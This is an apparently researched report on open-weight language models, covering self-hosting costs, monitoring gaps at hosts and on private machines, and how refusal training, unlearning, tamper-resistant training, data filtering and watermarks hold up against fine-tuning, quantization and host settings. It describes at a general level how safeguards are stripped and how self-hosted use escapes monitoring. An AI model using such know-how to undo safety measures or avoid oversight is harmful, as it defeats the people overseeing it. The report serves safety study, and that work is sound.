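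Home users can manage with less hardware than the table suggests. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista describes running Qwen3.6's 27- and 35-billion-parameter models on a gaming laptop whose graphics card has 16 GB of memory. The larger model doesn't fit on that card even at 4 bits, so the laptop has to keep part of it in slower main memory. Sagrista also uses a bigger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, through a hosted service, so one person can belong to two of these groups.

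The software for home use has become easy to install, and using it no longer means giving up much speed. Classmethod found that Ollama now produces text for a single user as fast as vLLM. People who want to serve many users still run into trouble. The user who loaded Qwen3.6-27B spent more than eight hours trying to run it under Windows on a 96 GB card. The program kept stopping with an out-of-memory error while half the card's memory was free. The user blamed the layer of Windows that runs Linux programs, and reported that switching to Linux solved the problem. Another participant later posted a working Windows configuration written by Anthropic's Claude. Technical skill is a weaker barrier than it was because AI models can supply some of it.

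In that configuration, one card handles 256 requests at once and produces about 2,000 tokens per second in total, or about eight for each request. This would be enough for a small firm whose employees each ask a question now and then. A firm that has to keep its data in Europe can rent a dedicated H100 or H200 server from the German company IONOS for a flat $3,990 a month, according to Sarı.

For a large organisation, the choice between buying and renting depends on how busy the server would be. At the median on-demand rate of $9.32 per GPU-hour, eight B300s cost about $75 an hour to rent, so a $600,000 server pays for itself after roughly eleven months of constant use. At the median reserved rate of $5.02, that takes about twenty months. Neither estimate includes electricity, and the eight GPUs alone draw up to 11 kilowatts. Amazon charges $142 an hour for the same type of server.

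Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Expertise is a real barrier, but money is less of one than the price of a server suggests, because servers can be rented. Someone who knows how to set up the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B could rent a server for about $1,800 a day and use the model without any host reading the prompts. Fine-tuning would cost more because training needs extra memory.

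Finding an available server may be harder than paying for one. Only 10 percent of the B300 listings in Sarı's index were marked as available in early November, although the status of others was unknown. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster of GPUs to "trying to buy drugs". Anyone who rents a server has to go through a cloud company, which knows who is paying even if it doesn't look at what the server is doing.

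### What hosts change

People without suitable hardware can use the largest open-weight models through hosts. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosts, lists four on its *Qwen* page that offer Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B: Fireworks, SiliconFlow, Venice and Alibaba's own cloud. All four charge the same list price. At that price, a day of programming help using a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $2.60.

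Many customers pay less because programs often resend the same text, and hosts charge only $0.25 per million tokens for input they have already processed. At the busiest of the four hosts, 81 percent of the input was repeated text, which lowered the average input price to $0.58 per million tokens.

Self-hosting rarely matches these prices. A server rented at $75 an hour would have to produce about 3,450 tokens per second to bring its cost down to $6 per million output tokens. The fastest host on OpenRouter's page produces about 110 tokens per second for one customer, so the server would need the equivalent of about thirty people using it around the clock. A host can keep its machines busy by combining requests from thousands of customers, which one person can't do. People who run the largest models on their own servers therefore usually do it for reasons other than price.

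The host can still see these customers and normally links their prompts to an account and a payment method. Requests sent through OpenRouter also pass through that company, which publishes the model's traffic over time and names the public applications that use it most. Requests sent to Alibaba's cloud go to the model's own developer. Hosts can look for misuse, but whether they do depends on their own policies and the law.

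### What the memory shortage does to local use

Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in 2025 for $1,999. By mid-September 2026, the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). On 15 November, the retailer Newegg had 21 versions in stock, starting at $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

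GPU prices are rising for at least two reasons. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, cites the rising cost of graphics memory. TweakTown adds that companies are buying gaming cards in bulk to put in AI servers.

Prices of cheaper graphics cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compares the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries and finds that graphics card prices rose 35 percent in three months. In the United States, the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in one month, though TechSpot calls that jump an outlier.

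Renting a gaming card is still cheap. An RTX 5090 rents for $0.72 an hour, so its launch price would have covered about four months of continuous rental, and its November price covers more than a year. At the November price, someone who uses a model for two hours a day would need over twelve years to recover the cost of the card. People who already own one are unaffected, but newcomers have a strong financial reason to rent or to use a host. High memory prices may shift some use towards companies that can keep records of it, at least for a while.

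Rental prices are also rising. Akash Network, which sells computing power, reports a median of $7.98 an hour for a B300 in August. Sarı's November figure is 17 percent higher, though the two figures may not cover the same companies. Akash also cites a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027. Hosts can spread these increases over many customers.

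### How far home models trail the best closed ones

The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on one gaming graphics card matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

In Epoch's data, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released in late July 2025, scored 71 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first closed model in the data to score that high was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75 percent in December 2024, a little under eight months earlier.

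Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work through October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag should be longer for models that run on a single card, since the best open-weight models are far too big to fit on one.

A rough update based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several public tests, would put Qwen3.8-27B only about five months behind closed models. The investor Tunguz reported in August 2026 that it scored 52, one point more than GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 28 times as many parameters. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) had calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, or about March.

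That figure is probably too low. Epoch warns that a developer can tune a small model for well-known tests, and the model may then do worse at ordinary work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models of all sizes trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. If the same four-month difference applies to Qwen3.8-27B, its real lag is about nine months, in the middle of Epoch's range. The lag may be slightly longer for home users, because the model takes 54 GB at 16 bits and they have to run a compressed copy, which may not be quite as good as the version that was tested.

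Small models also know fewer facts. Sagrista finds that Qwen3.6's small models lack the broad knowledge of much larger ones but come close to them when they have the right tools. The gap therefore matters less for writing code with a search tool than for answering questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

The models that laptops can run have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score among models a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on the same index in the two years to May 2026. The article describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law, but the comparison means little because a model that scores 40 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 20.

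### Counting downloads and users

Nobody can say with much confidence how many people run a given open-weight model. Tse and colleagues note that decentralised release makes a model's spread, use and effects harder to track. Download counts are the usual substitute, and Casper and colleagues give a figure of three million a month for gpt-oss-120b.

Download counts can greatly overstate the number of users. An inference framework downloads the weights automatically if they aren't on the machine, so a company that keeps starting new servers may download the same model hundreds of times. Automated software tests also cause repeated downloads. Some people download a model, try it and never use it again.

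Download counts can also greatly understate use, because a host needs only one download to serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face's figures exclude copies from other repositories or colleagues, and quantized versions are counted separately on their own pages. Guo and colleagues' figure of 600 fine-tuned versions of one small Gemma model suggests how widely use can be spread across derivatives, although many of them probably have hardly any users.

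Traffic through hosts is a better measure of actual use. OpenRouter's page shows that one host handled 53 percent of the tokens its customers exchanged with Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the smallest of the four hosts handled 4 percent. These figures cover only part of the market, because they leave out everyone who deals with the hosts directly.

Self-hosted use is barely recorded anywhere. The working configuration on Qwen's discussion page loads the model from a local copy without contacting Hugging Face at startup, and it turns off the usage statistics that vLLM would otherwise collect. A server with this configuration can handle 256 requests at a time for years and add only one download to the public count.

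## Which safeguards survive when someone else runs the model?

Once a model runs outside the developer's service, system-level safeguards apply only if the new operator rebuilds them. Some weight-level safeguards last much longer than others. A little further training can undo a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Teaching the model knowledge it never learned is harder, although a user can sometimes supply the missing information in the prompt.

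### Eleven safeguards in three settings

The table shows who controls each safeguard and what is left of it when the model moves to a host or a private machine.

| Safeguard | Developer's service | Inference host | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer can scan the traffic | The host can scan it; the developer learns only what the host shares | None, unless the user keeps logs |
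| Input and output filters | The developer runs them, and users can't turn them off | The host decides whether to run any | The user can leave them out |
| Identity checks | The developer sets them | The host sets them, and may ask only for a payment method | None for the model, though a cloud company knows who rents its servers |
| Account bans | Cut the user off from the model | Cut the user off from one host | No account to ban |
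| Rate limits | The developer sets them | The host sets them | Only the hardware limits use |
| Patches | Reach every user at once | Reach customers when the host installs them | Reach the user only if the user installs them |
| Withdrawal | Ends all access | Each host decides for itself | Has no effect on existing copies |
| Refusal training | Binds unless a user finds a prompt that defeats it | The same, if the host serves the original weights | Binds until someone retrains the model or picks an altered copy |
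| Unlearning | Hides knowledge from ordinary users | The same, if the host serves the original weights | A short fine-tuning run usually brings the knowledge back |
| Filtered training data | The model lacks the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge until someone teaches it or supplies it in the prompt |
| Watermarks | The developer can mark text as the model produces it | The host decides, unless the mark is in the weights | Only a mark in the weights remains, and later changes can weaken it |

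A third-party host could monitor usage, filter content, check identities and ban accounts as strictly as any developer does. But it has to choose to do so, and a user banned by one host can move the same day to another that offers the same model.

Rate limits restrict how much automated work one customer can do, such as sending thousands of tailored scam messages. Someone who runs the model on a private machine is limited only by the speed of the hardware.

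Users of closed models also find prompts that defeat refusal training, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have weakened safeguards through the fine-tuning services some developers offer. But the developer of a closed model can notice such an attack, block the account and change the model for everyone.

### What the developer can no longer see or repair

A developer that serves its own model can keep a record of what people ask it. When a new kind of misuse comes to light, staff can search that record, see how common the problem is and close the accounts involved. They can't do this for copies that run elsewhere.

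*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 87 papers and what experts told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at three workshops in 2025. NIST published the report as AI 800-4. One participant said, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract." This is expert opinion, and only a short passage of the report deals with open-weight models, but the claim needs little measurement because it follows from how downloads work.

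Even when a host has logs, the developer may never see them. According to the literature that Rao and colleagues review, developers learn how others use their models only if the companies deploying them monitor use and share what they find. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent that. A licence that bans certain uses also has little force if nobody checks for violations. Workshop participants said that many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of service, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material.

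Tse and colleagues suggest that developers use indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, to guess what people do with downloaded ones. Alibaba, for example, could study misuse of its hosted Qwen service. This method probably misses the most determined abusers, who have good reason to avoid a monitored service.

Developers can't force an update either, so they can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch. Derivatives make this harder, because anyone who fine-tuned the flawed version has to repeat the work on the corrected one. Tse and colleagues warn that one flaw in a widely used base model can cause related failures in many products.

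Withdrawing a model from download can still slow its spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and the developer can make the old model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. The replacement should attract ordinary users, who tend to move to newer models anyway, but it won't attract anyone who wants the old model because of its flaw.

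Attribution is also weak. Investigators may want to trace a harmful output or a suspicious model file to the model it came from. Researchers can compare two models' weights to test whether one descends from the other, but Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. The methods struggle with merged models, because they mostly assume a single parent, and with distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs and need not share its architecture. Even after a correct match, finding the person who used the model requires other evidence, such as payment records or seized computers. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled who bears responsibility if someone modified the model before the harm occurred.

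### Refusal training is cheap to undo

Refusal training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring the old behaviour back. The UK AI Security Institute says that dozens of examples and minutes of training are enough to undo current safety fine-tuning, including methods designed to resist tampering.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken them. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products may make the model less safe without noticing, because the product answers look fine.

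Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves, because others have already published altered copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face associated with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 hold original altered models, 8,164 hold compressed copies, and the rest hold merged models and datasets. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the candidates, so some labels are probably wrong, and many of the repositories may hold the same weights. The paper also counts 1,643 applications on GitHub that use such a model, recommend one or select one by default.

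An earlier count, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, of which Hugging Face had flagged about a sixth. The two studies define their subject differently, so the difference between their counts does not measure growth. The most downloaded model in the earlier study, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer published without refusal training, so there was none to remove. It accounts for about a ninth of all downloads in the study, which makes the reported average of 15,461 per model a poor guide to how often a typical model was downloaded.

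People who can't remove a model's safeguards themselves can still misuse it by downloading an altered copy. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Only some of these groups can retrain a very large model, but once one team publishes a retrained version, anyone can download it. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a safeguarded model and its stripped version widens as models get larger. Removing refusal training therefore exposes more dangerous capabilities in a larger model.

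### Why unlearning and tamper-resistant training have disappointed

Researchers have tried to build stronger safeguards into finished models. Unlearning adjusts the weights to suppress particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant training aims to stop later fine-tuning from restoring the unwanted behaviour, often by simulating such attacks during training and penalising the model when they succeed.

Neither has held up well. Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. But Casper and colleagues found in their review that when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

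A likely reason is that these methods make knowledge harder to reach without erasing it. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ten such examples can't teach a model virology, so the model must have retained that knowledge.

Another reason defenders report better results than outsiders is that they usually train against a narrow class of attacks and then test against similar ones. Small changes in an attack's settings, such as how far each step moves the weights, can decide whether it works. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests, which its researchers ran on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Shared tests should make inflated claims easier to spot.

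### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep unwanted knowledge out of a model from the start, since a finished model may retain what it has learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models shared one design and differed mainly in their training text.

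The team had an AI model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, such as research on making viruses more transmissible. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. For a shorter final phase, the team also tried a gentler filter, which passed flagged documents to a second AI model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The gentler filter cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4 percent to 5 percent. Running the second model used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

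The team tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Random guessing scores 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

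The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous documents they had missed, using about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The models showed substantial resistance to learning the material throughout. The best safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics.

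Manipulating the models' internal activations (the numbers that pass between layers) worked better than the other attacks, recovering a surprising amount of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. It failed on the harder version, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models to guess well rather than uncovering hidden knowledge.

The team tested common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology, and found no apparent loss from filtering. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the models were weaker than other open models of their size. The filters also removed a lot of harmless science, and standard tests might miss how that affects, for example, a model meant for medical research.

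O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost $100 to $200 to rent at 2026 prices. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think the shortage of good training text may be a bigger obstacle, noting that the makers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. But that sum includes expert-written questions, so it overstates the cost of the text alone. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear whether obtaining data is a meaningful obstacle.

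### Where filtering fails

A model that lacks a piece of information can still use it when a user supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the models were fine-tuned. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

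How much this matters depends on who finds the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can retrieve a dangerous passage, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. That holds when one passage answers the question. A long project requires knowing what to search for and which papers to trust, and human experts are much better at this than novices. A model trained on filtered data might do as badly as a novice, in which case filtering would still help. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

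Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained on text without toxic language don't reliably resist attempts to make them toxic, and some become easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small share of documents but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply almost anywhere in its training data. Cyberattack skills may be an especially hard case, because finding a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it.

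The results also may not hold for leading models. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers disclose too little about their filters for outsiders to compare them.

### What 2026 added

Later work has strengthened the case for intervening early, though on small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, whereas earlier filters had removed whole documents. If a history of a hospital contains two sentences on drug doses, the model trains on the rest and never has to predict those two. In one version, a placeholder also replaces them so that the model can't see them. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology, in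 models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text as poorly as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on large models. However, the factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the model starts, and an attacker doesn't need 7,000 times the effort to catch up. Rathi and Radford also found filtering about ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method, close to the *Deep Ignorance* result.

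They also tested the common worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and, during the same training run, repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. Their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduces performance on other text, but the trade-off improved as models grew. If outside attackers confirm the result, it would be the largest advance since *Deep Ignorance*, but the record of earlier defences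 is a reason to wait for that confirmation.

A more sceptical result comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Let $D_H$ be a set of harmful documents and $\Theta$ the weights after training. If a filter removes every one of those documents, then

$$I(D_H;\Theta) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The weights then reveal nothing about that particular set of documents. But the equation leaves open what the model learned from safe text on neighbouring subjects, and it has no bearing on how fast the model would learn the harmful material later. In the paper's experiments, rescaling some internal parameters changed the speed of relearning even though the model's outputs stayed the same and no more data had gone missing. A developer therefore can't prove that a model is safe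 to publish by showing that its training data was clean. It has to attack the model and see. Slow relearning in one such test could also be a quirk of scaling that a different attack would avoid.

Two other ideas are at an earlier stage. Some researchers try to confine dangerous skills to a separate part of the model during training, so the developer can leave that part out of the release. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company that released Inkling is studying whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence at all.

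No published test of these methods has used a model close in size to the largest open-weight models. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has about 350 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and it can reason at length and use tools, which they couldn't. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so they may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that a stricter cut-off can make up for an inaccurate filter, but it also removes more harmless text.

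### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually can't tell which of these safeguards a downloaded model has. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned curating data for safety. Some of these described curation at later training stages, which probably gives less durable protection than filtering at the start. Qwen3's documentation had one to three sentences on data curation for safety, and DeepSeek-R1's had none. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or ways of tracing copies. Only OpenAI reported what happened when testers fine-tuned its model, gpt-oss, for harm.

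Developers may do more than they document, but a wider review supports the same conclusion. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 37 open-weight model families met all four of their proposed evaluation standards.

### Watermarks in open models

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with the right key recognise a model's text. In one common method, the software that picks each token favours a secret half of the vocabulary, and the half changes from token to token. An unmarked 200-token text should contain about 100 favoured tokens, give or take seven, so a text with 130 is almost certainly watermarked.

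Since this happens in the serving software, anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out. An open-weight model needs a mark in the weights, so that it produces the favoured tokens more often whatever software runs it. Later changes to the weights can weaken this effect. If fine-tuning brought the count in the example down from 130 to 108, nobody could distinguish it from chance. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, merging, quantization and pruning (deleting less important weights) can each make current marks undetectable. People routinely make these changes to open-weight models without meaning to hide where a text came from.

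Researchers have been trying to make watermarks more durable. *OpenStamp* (2026) adds a watermark to Llama-2-7B and tests it after quantization and after fine-tuning on up to 60 million tokens of web text. It also trains the watermarked model to follow instructions, and notes that after such training a watermark can remain strong in general text but fade in replies to instructions. This matters because most people use these models by giving them instructions. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) studies models combined by averaging their weights. With its method, merging restored some of the signal lost in fine-tuning, and the merged models were always easier to detect than models that had only been fine-tuned.

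Both papers set their detectors to flag 1 percent of unmarked text by mistake. That rate is reasonable for comparing methods, but a school or social network that checked a million human-written texts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

Even a perfect watermark would not prevent misuse by itself. It could help researchers and websites trace a wave of fake reviews to a particular model, but not to the person who used it, since thousands of people may have downloaded that model. The UK AI Security Institute compares model-tracing techniques to forensic fingerprinting, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It expects the main obstacle to be getting repositories to adopt these techniques.

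### Whether removable safeguards are worth including

A safeguard that anyone can remove is still useful, because not every user wants to remove it. Most companies that build on an open-weight model would be embarrassed if it gave a customer instructions for making a weapon, and they have no reason to retrain it to do so. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that even filters which users can trivially disable protect against accidents and against misuse by unsophisticated people, and give other developers something to build into their products. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA all publish separate filter models that can check the prompts and answers of their open-weight models. A small firm can install one in an afternoon, whereas building its own would take months.

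The protection against casual misuse is probably weaker than it was, because it depends on how much effort it takes to get a model without safeguards. That used to require retraining a model, but now a person can pick an altered one from a list. Users of an application that selects an altered model by default need no effort at all. Others still have to look for one, and mainstream hosts usually serve the original weights. These obstacles don't stop a skilled person who plans to misuse a model.

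Safeguards also work better together. When O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered training data with circuit breaking, the models resisted more kinds of attack than with either one alone, because filtering limited the knowledge stored in the models and circuit breaking limited how they used information in the prompt. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own use can also combine safeguards. It can retest the model's refusals, which fine-tuning may have weakened, and run a filter in front of the model in case the refusals fail.

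## Does a model behave the same on every host?

Hosts serving the same weights can get very different results. Epoch AI tested Z.ai's GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts on the science test GPQA Diamond. According to The Decoder, accuracy was about 80 percent at Together and Fireworks but below 40 percent at Mancer and AtlasCloud. The test has 198 questions, so chance would rarely move a score of 80 percent by more than six points.

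A host's customer depends on more than the model's weights. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes what should be tested as a combination of the model, its version, its numerical precision, the serving settings and the behaviour of the interface. The customer usually sees only the answers and a model name that the host supplies. The result of a safety test also applies to one such combination, and may not hold when any part of it changes.

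### Where the differences come from

The chat template can determine whether a model refuses at all. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, refused 65 of 75 biology prompts when they were in its proper template and none otherwise. Some of the prompts were harmless, so 65 refusals is too many. The refusals depended on the template's markers, which the serving software adds, probably because the model learned to refuse in conversations that contained them.

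Hosts also choose the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's first message. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a site where people compare models' answers, at first ran open-weight models without one, while closed models typically came with default instructions. One open-weight model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. If a developer relies on its system prompt for some of a model's caution, the model loses that caution on a host that leaves the prompt out.

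Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated complaints about low test scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings (*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*). Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. Sampling can also affect whether a model refuses a request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied only the temperature and the random seed, and found that four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were inconsistent about refusing 6.7 to 12 percent of prompts.

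Some hosts limit the same model to shorter inputs than others do. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured this in late 2025 and also found large differences in speed and error handling. Some failed requests returned a success code and an empty reply, which an automated safety test could easily count as a refusal. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, so they have a commercial interest in showing that hosts differ.

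### How fluent text can hide a broken port

Faulty kernels sometimes produce obvious nonsense, as in the unfinished llama.cpp port of Qwen3-Next. Other mistakes leave the text readable. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 in vLLM and match Moonshot's service on a test of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 tool calls, all valid, while the engineer's copy produced 218. Nearly all requests to the copy still finished without an error, and most ended in ordinary text.

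The engineer found three faults in how vLLM and Kimi's chat template worked together:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the options that its code names explicitly, and Kimi's code did not name this one.
- vLLM turned empty messages into a list, and the template then printed the list's raw code into the prompt.
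- vLLM's parser threw away any tool call whose identifier departed slightly from the official format. Moonshot's service avoided this problem by correcting the identifiers in earlier messages before the model read them.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, and vLLM had no equivalent. Part of the official service's perfect score therefore came from software that was not in the download.

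This kind of error can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model will use its tools to attack another computer. If the parser discards four out of five tool calls, the model will seem passive, and the next software update may make it much more capable of harm without any change to the weights. A user warns on Qwen's discussion page that a commonly used parser leaves Qwen3.6's tool calls as plain text, which can have the same effect.

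### Comparing hosts with a trusted copy

Moonshot AI now publishes six checks for hosts, covering sampling settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The company calls the gap between its own service and other hosts "widespread", though it competes with those hosts for customers.

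A model can behave differently on different hosts even when its output is valid. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from November 2025 show that every tool call Kimi K2 Thinking made through Fireworks was valid, but it made 1,703 calls there, compared with 1,958 through Moonshot's standard service and 1,984 through its faster one. The two Moonshot services differ by about 1 percent, so the 13 percent shortfall at Fireworks is unlikely to be chance.

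Independent testers have found differences as well. Within days of OpenAI releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared it across hosts. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) notes that scores varied most on a mathematics competition, even though each score was an average of 32 runs. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that Amazon's Bedrock service scored about 10 points below the leading host on that test and 6 points below on GPQA Diamond, but that later scores were higher. Some of the gap may therefore have come from early faults that hosts later fixed. ndurner also ran security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b using two combinations of hardware and software, and the results sometimes differed by 10 points or more.

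Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a regular index for such comparisons in August 2026. The company runs the official weights on its own machines and scores each host as a percentage of that result. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* requires the same sampling settings for every host, with the developer's recommended temperature where there is one.

Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, compare the text itself. They ask a host's copy to write 500 tokens and then have a trusted copy calculate how likely it would have been to write each one:

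$$D = \left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\log p_t(y_t) - H(p_t)\Big)\right|$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token the host's copy wrote at position $t$, and $p_t$ is the trusted copy's probabilities for that position. The first term measures how surprising the token is under $p_t$, and $H(p_t)$ is the average surprise if the trusted copy were writing. If both copies behave identically, the terms nearly cancel over a long text. A large $D$ means something differs, but doesn't show the cause.

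They applied this test 20 times to each of seven services offering DeepSeek models. The deviations had little detectable relation to scores on GPQA Diamond. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, services with occasional large deviations did worse as the tasks required more output from the model. Seven services are too few to confirm this pattern, but it makes sense. If a host sends 1 percent of requests to a faulty machine, a single question will rarely reach it, but a task with 100 requests has a 63 percent chance of reaching it at least once.

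*DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and found that some diverged from a reference copy much more than others did. *DiFR* cautions that a different chat template or tokenizer can cause this without making the answers worse.

Poor hosting also affects estimates of the capability lag. *How far behind are open models?* points out that people with private tests may run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosts to protect their questions. If those hosts serve a degraded version, the test understates what someone with a correct copy could do.

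### Quantization can change refusals without hurting quality

Most people who run models at home use quantized (compressed) copies, often made by someone other than the developer. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six models and various formats, including uncompressed baselines. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the main quality score rose by 8, so someone who checked only that score would have approved the model.

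Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models.

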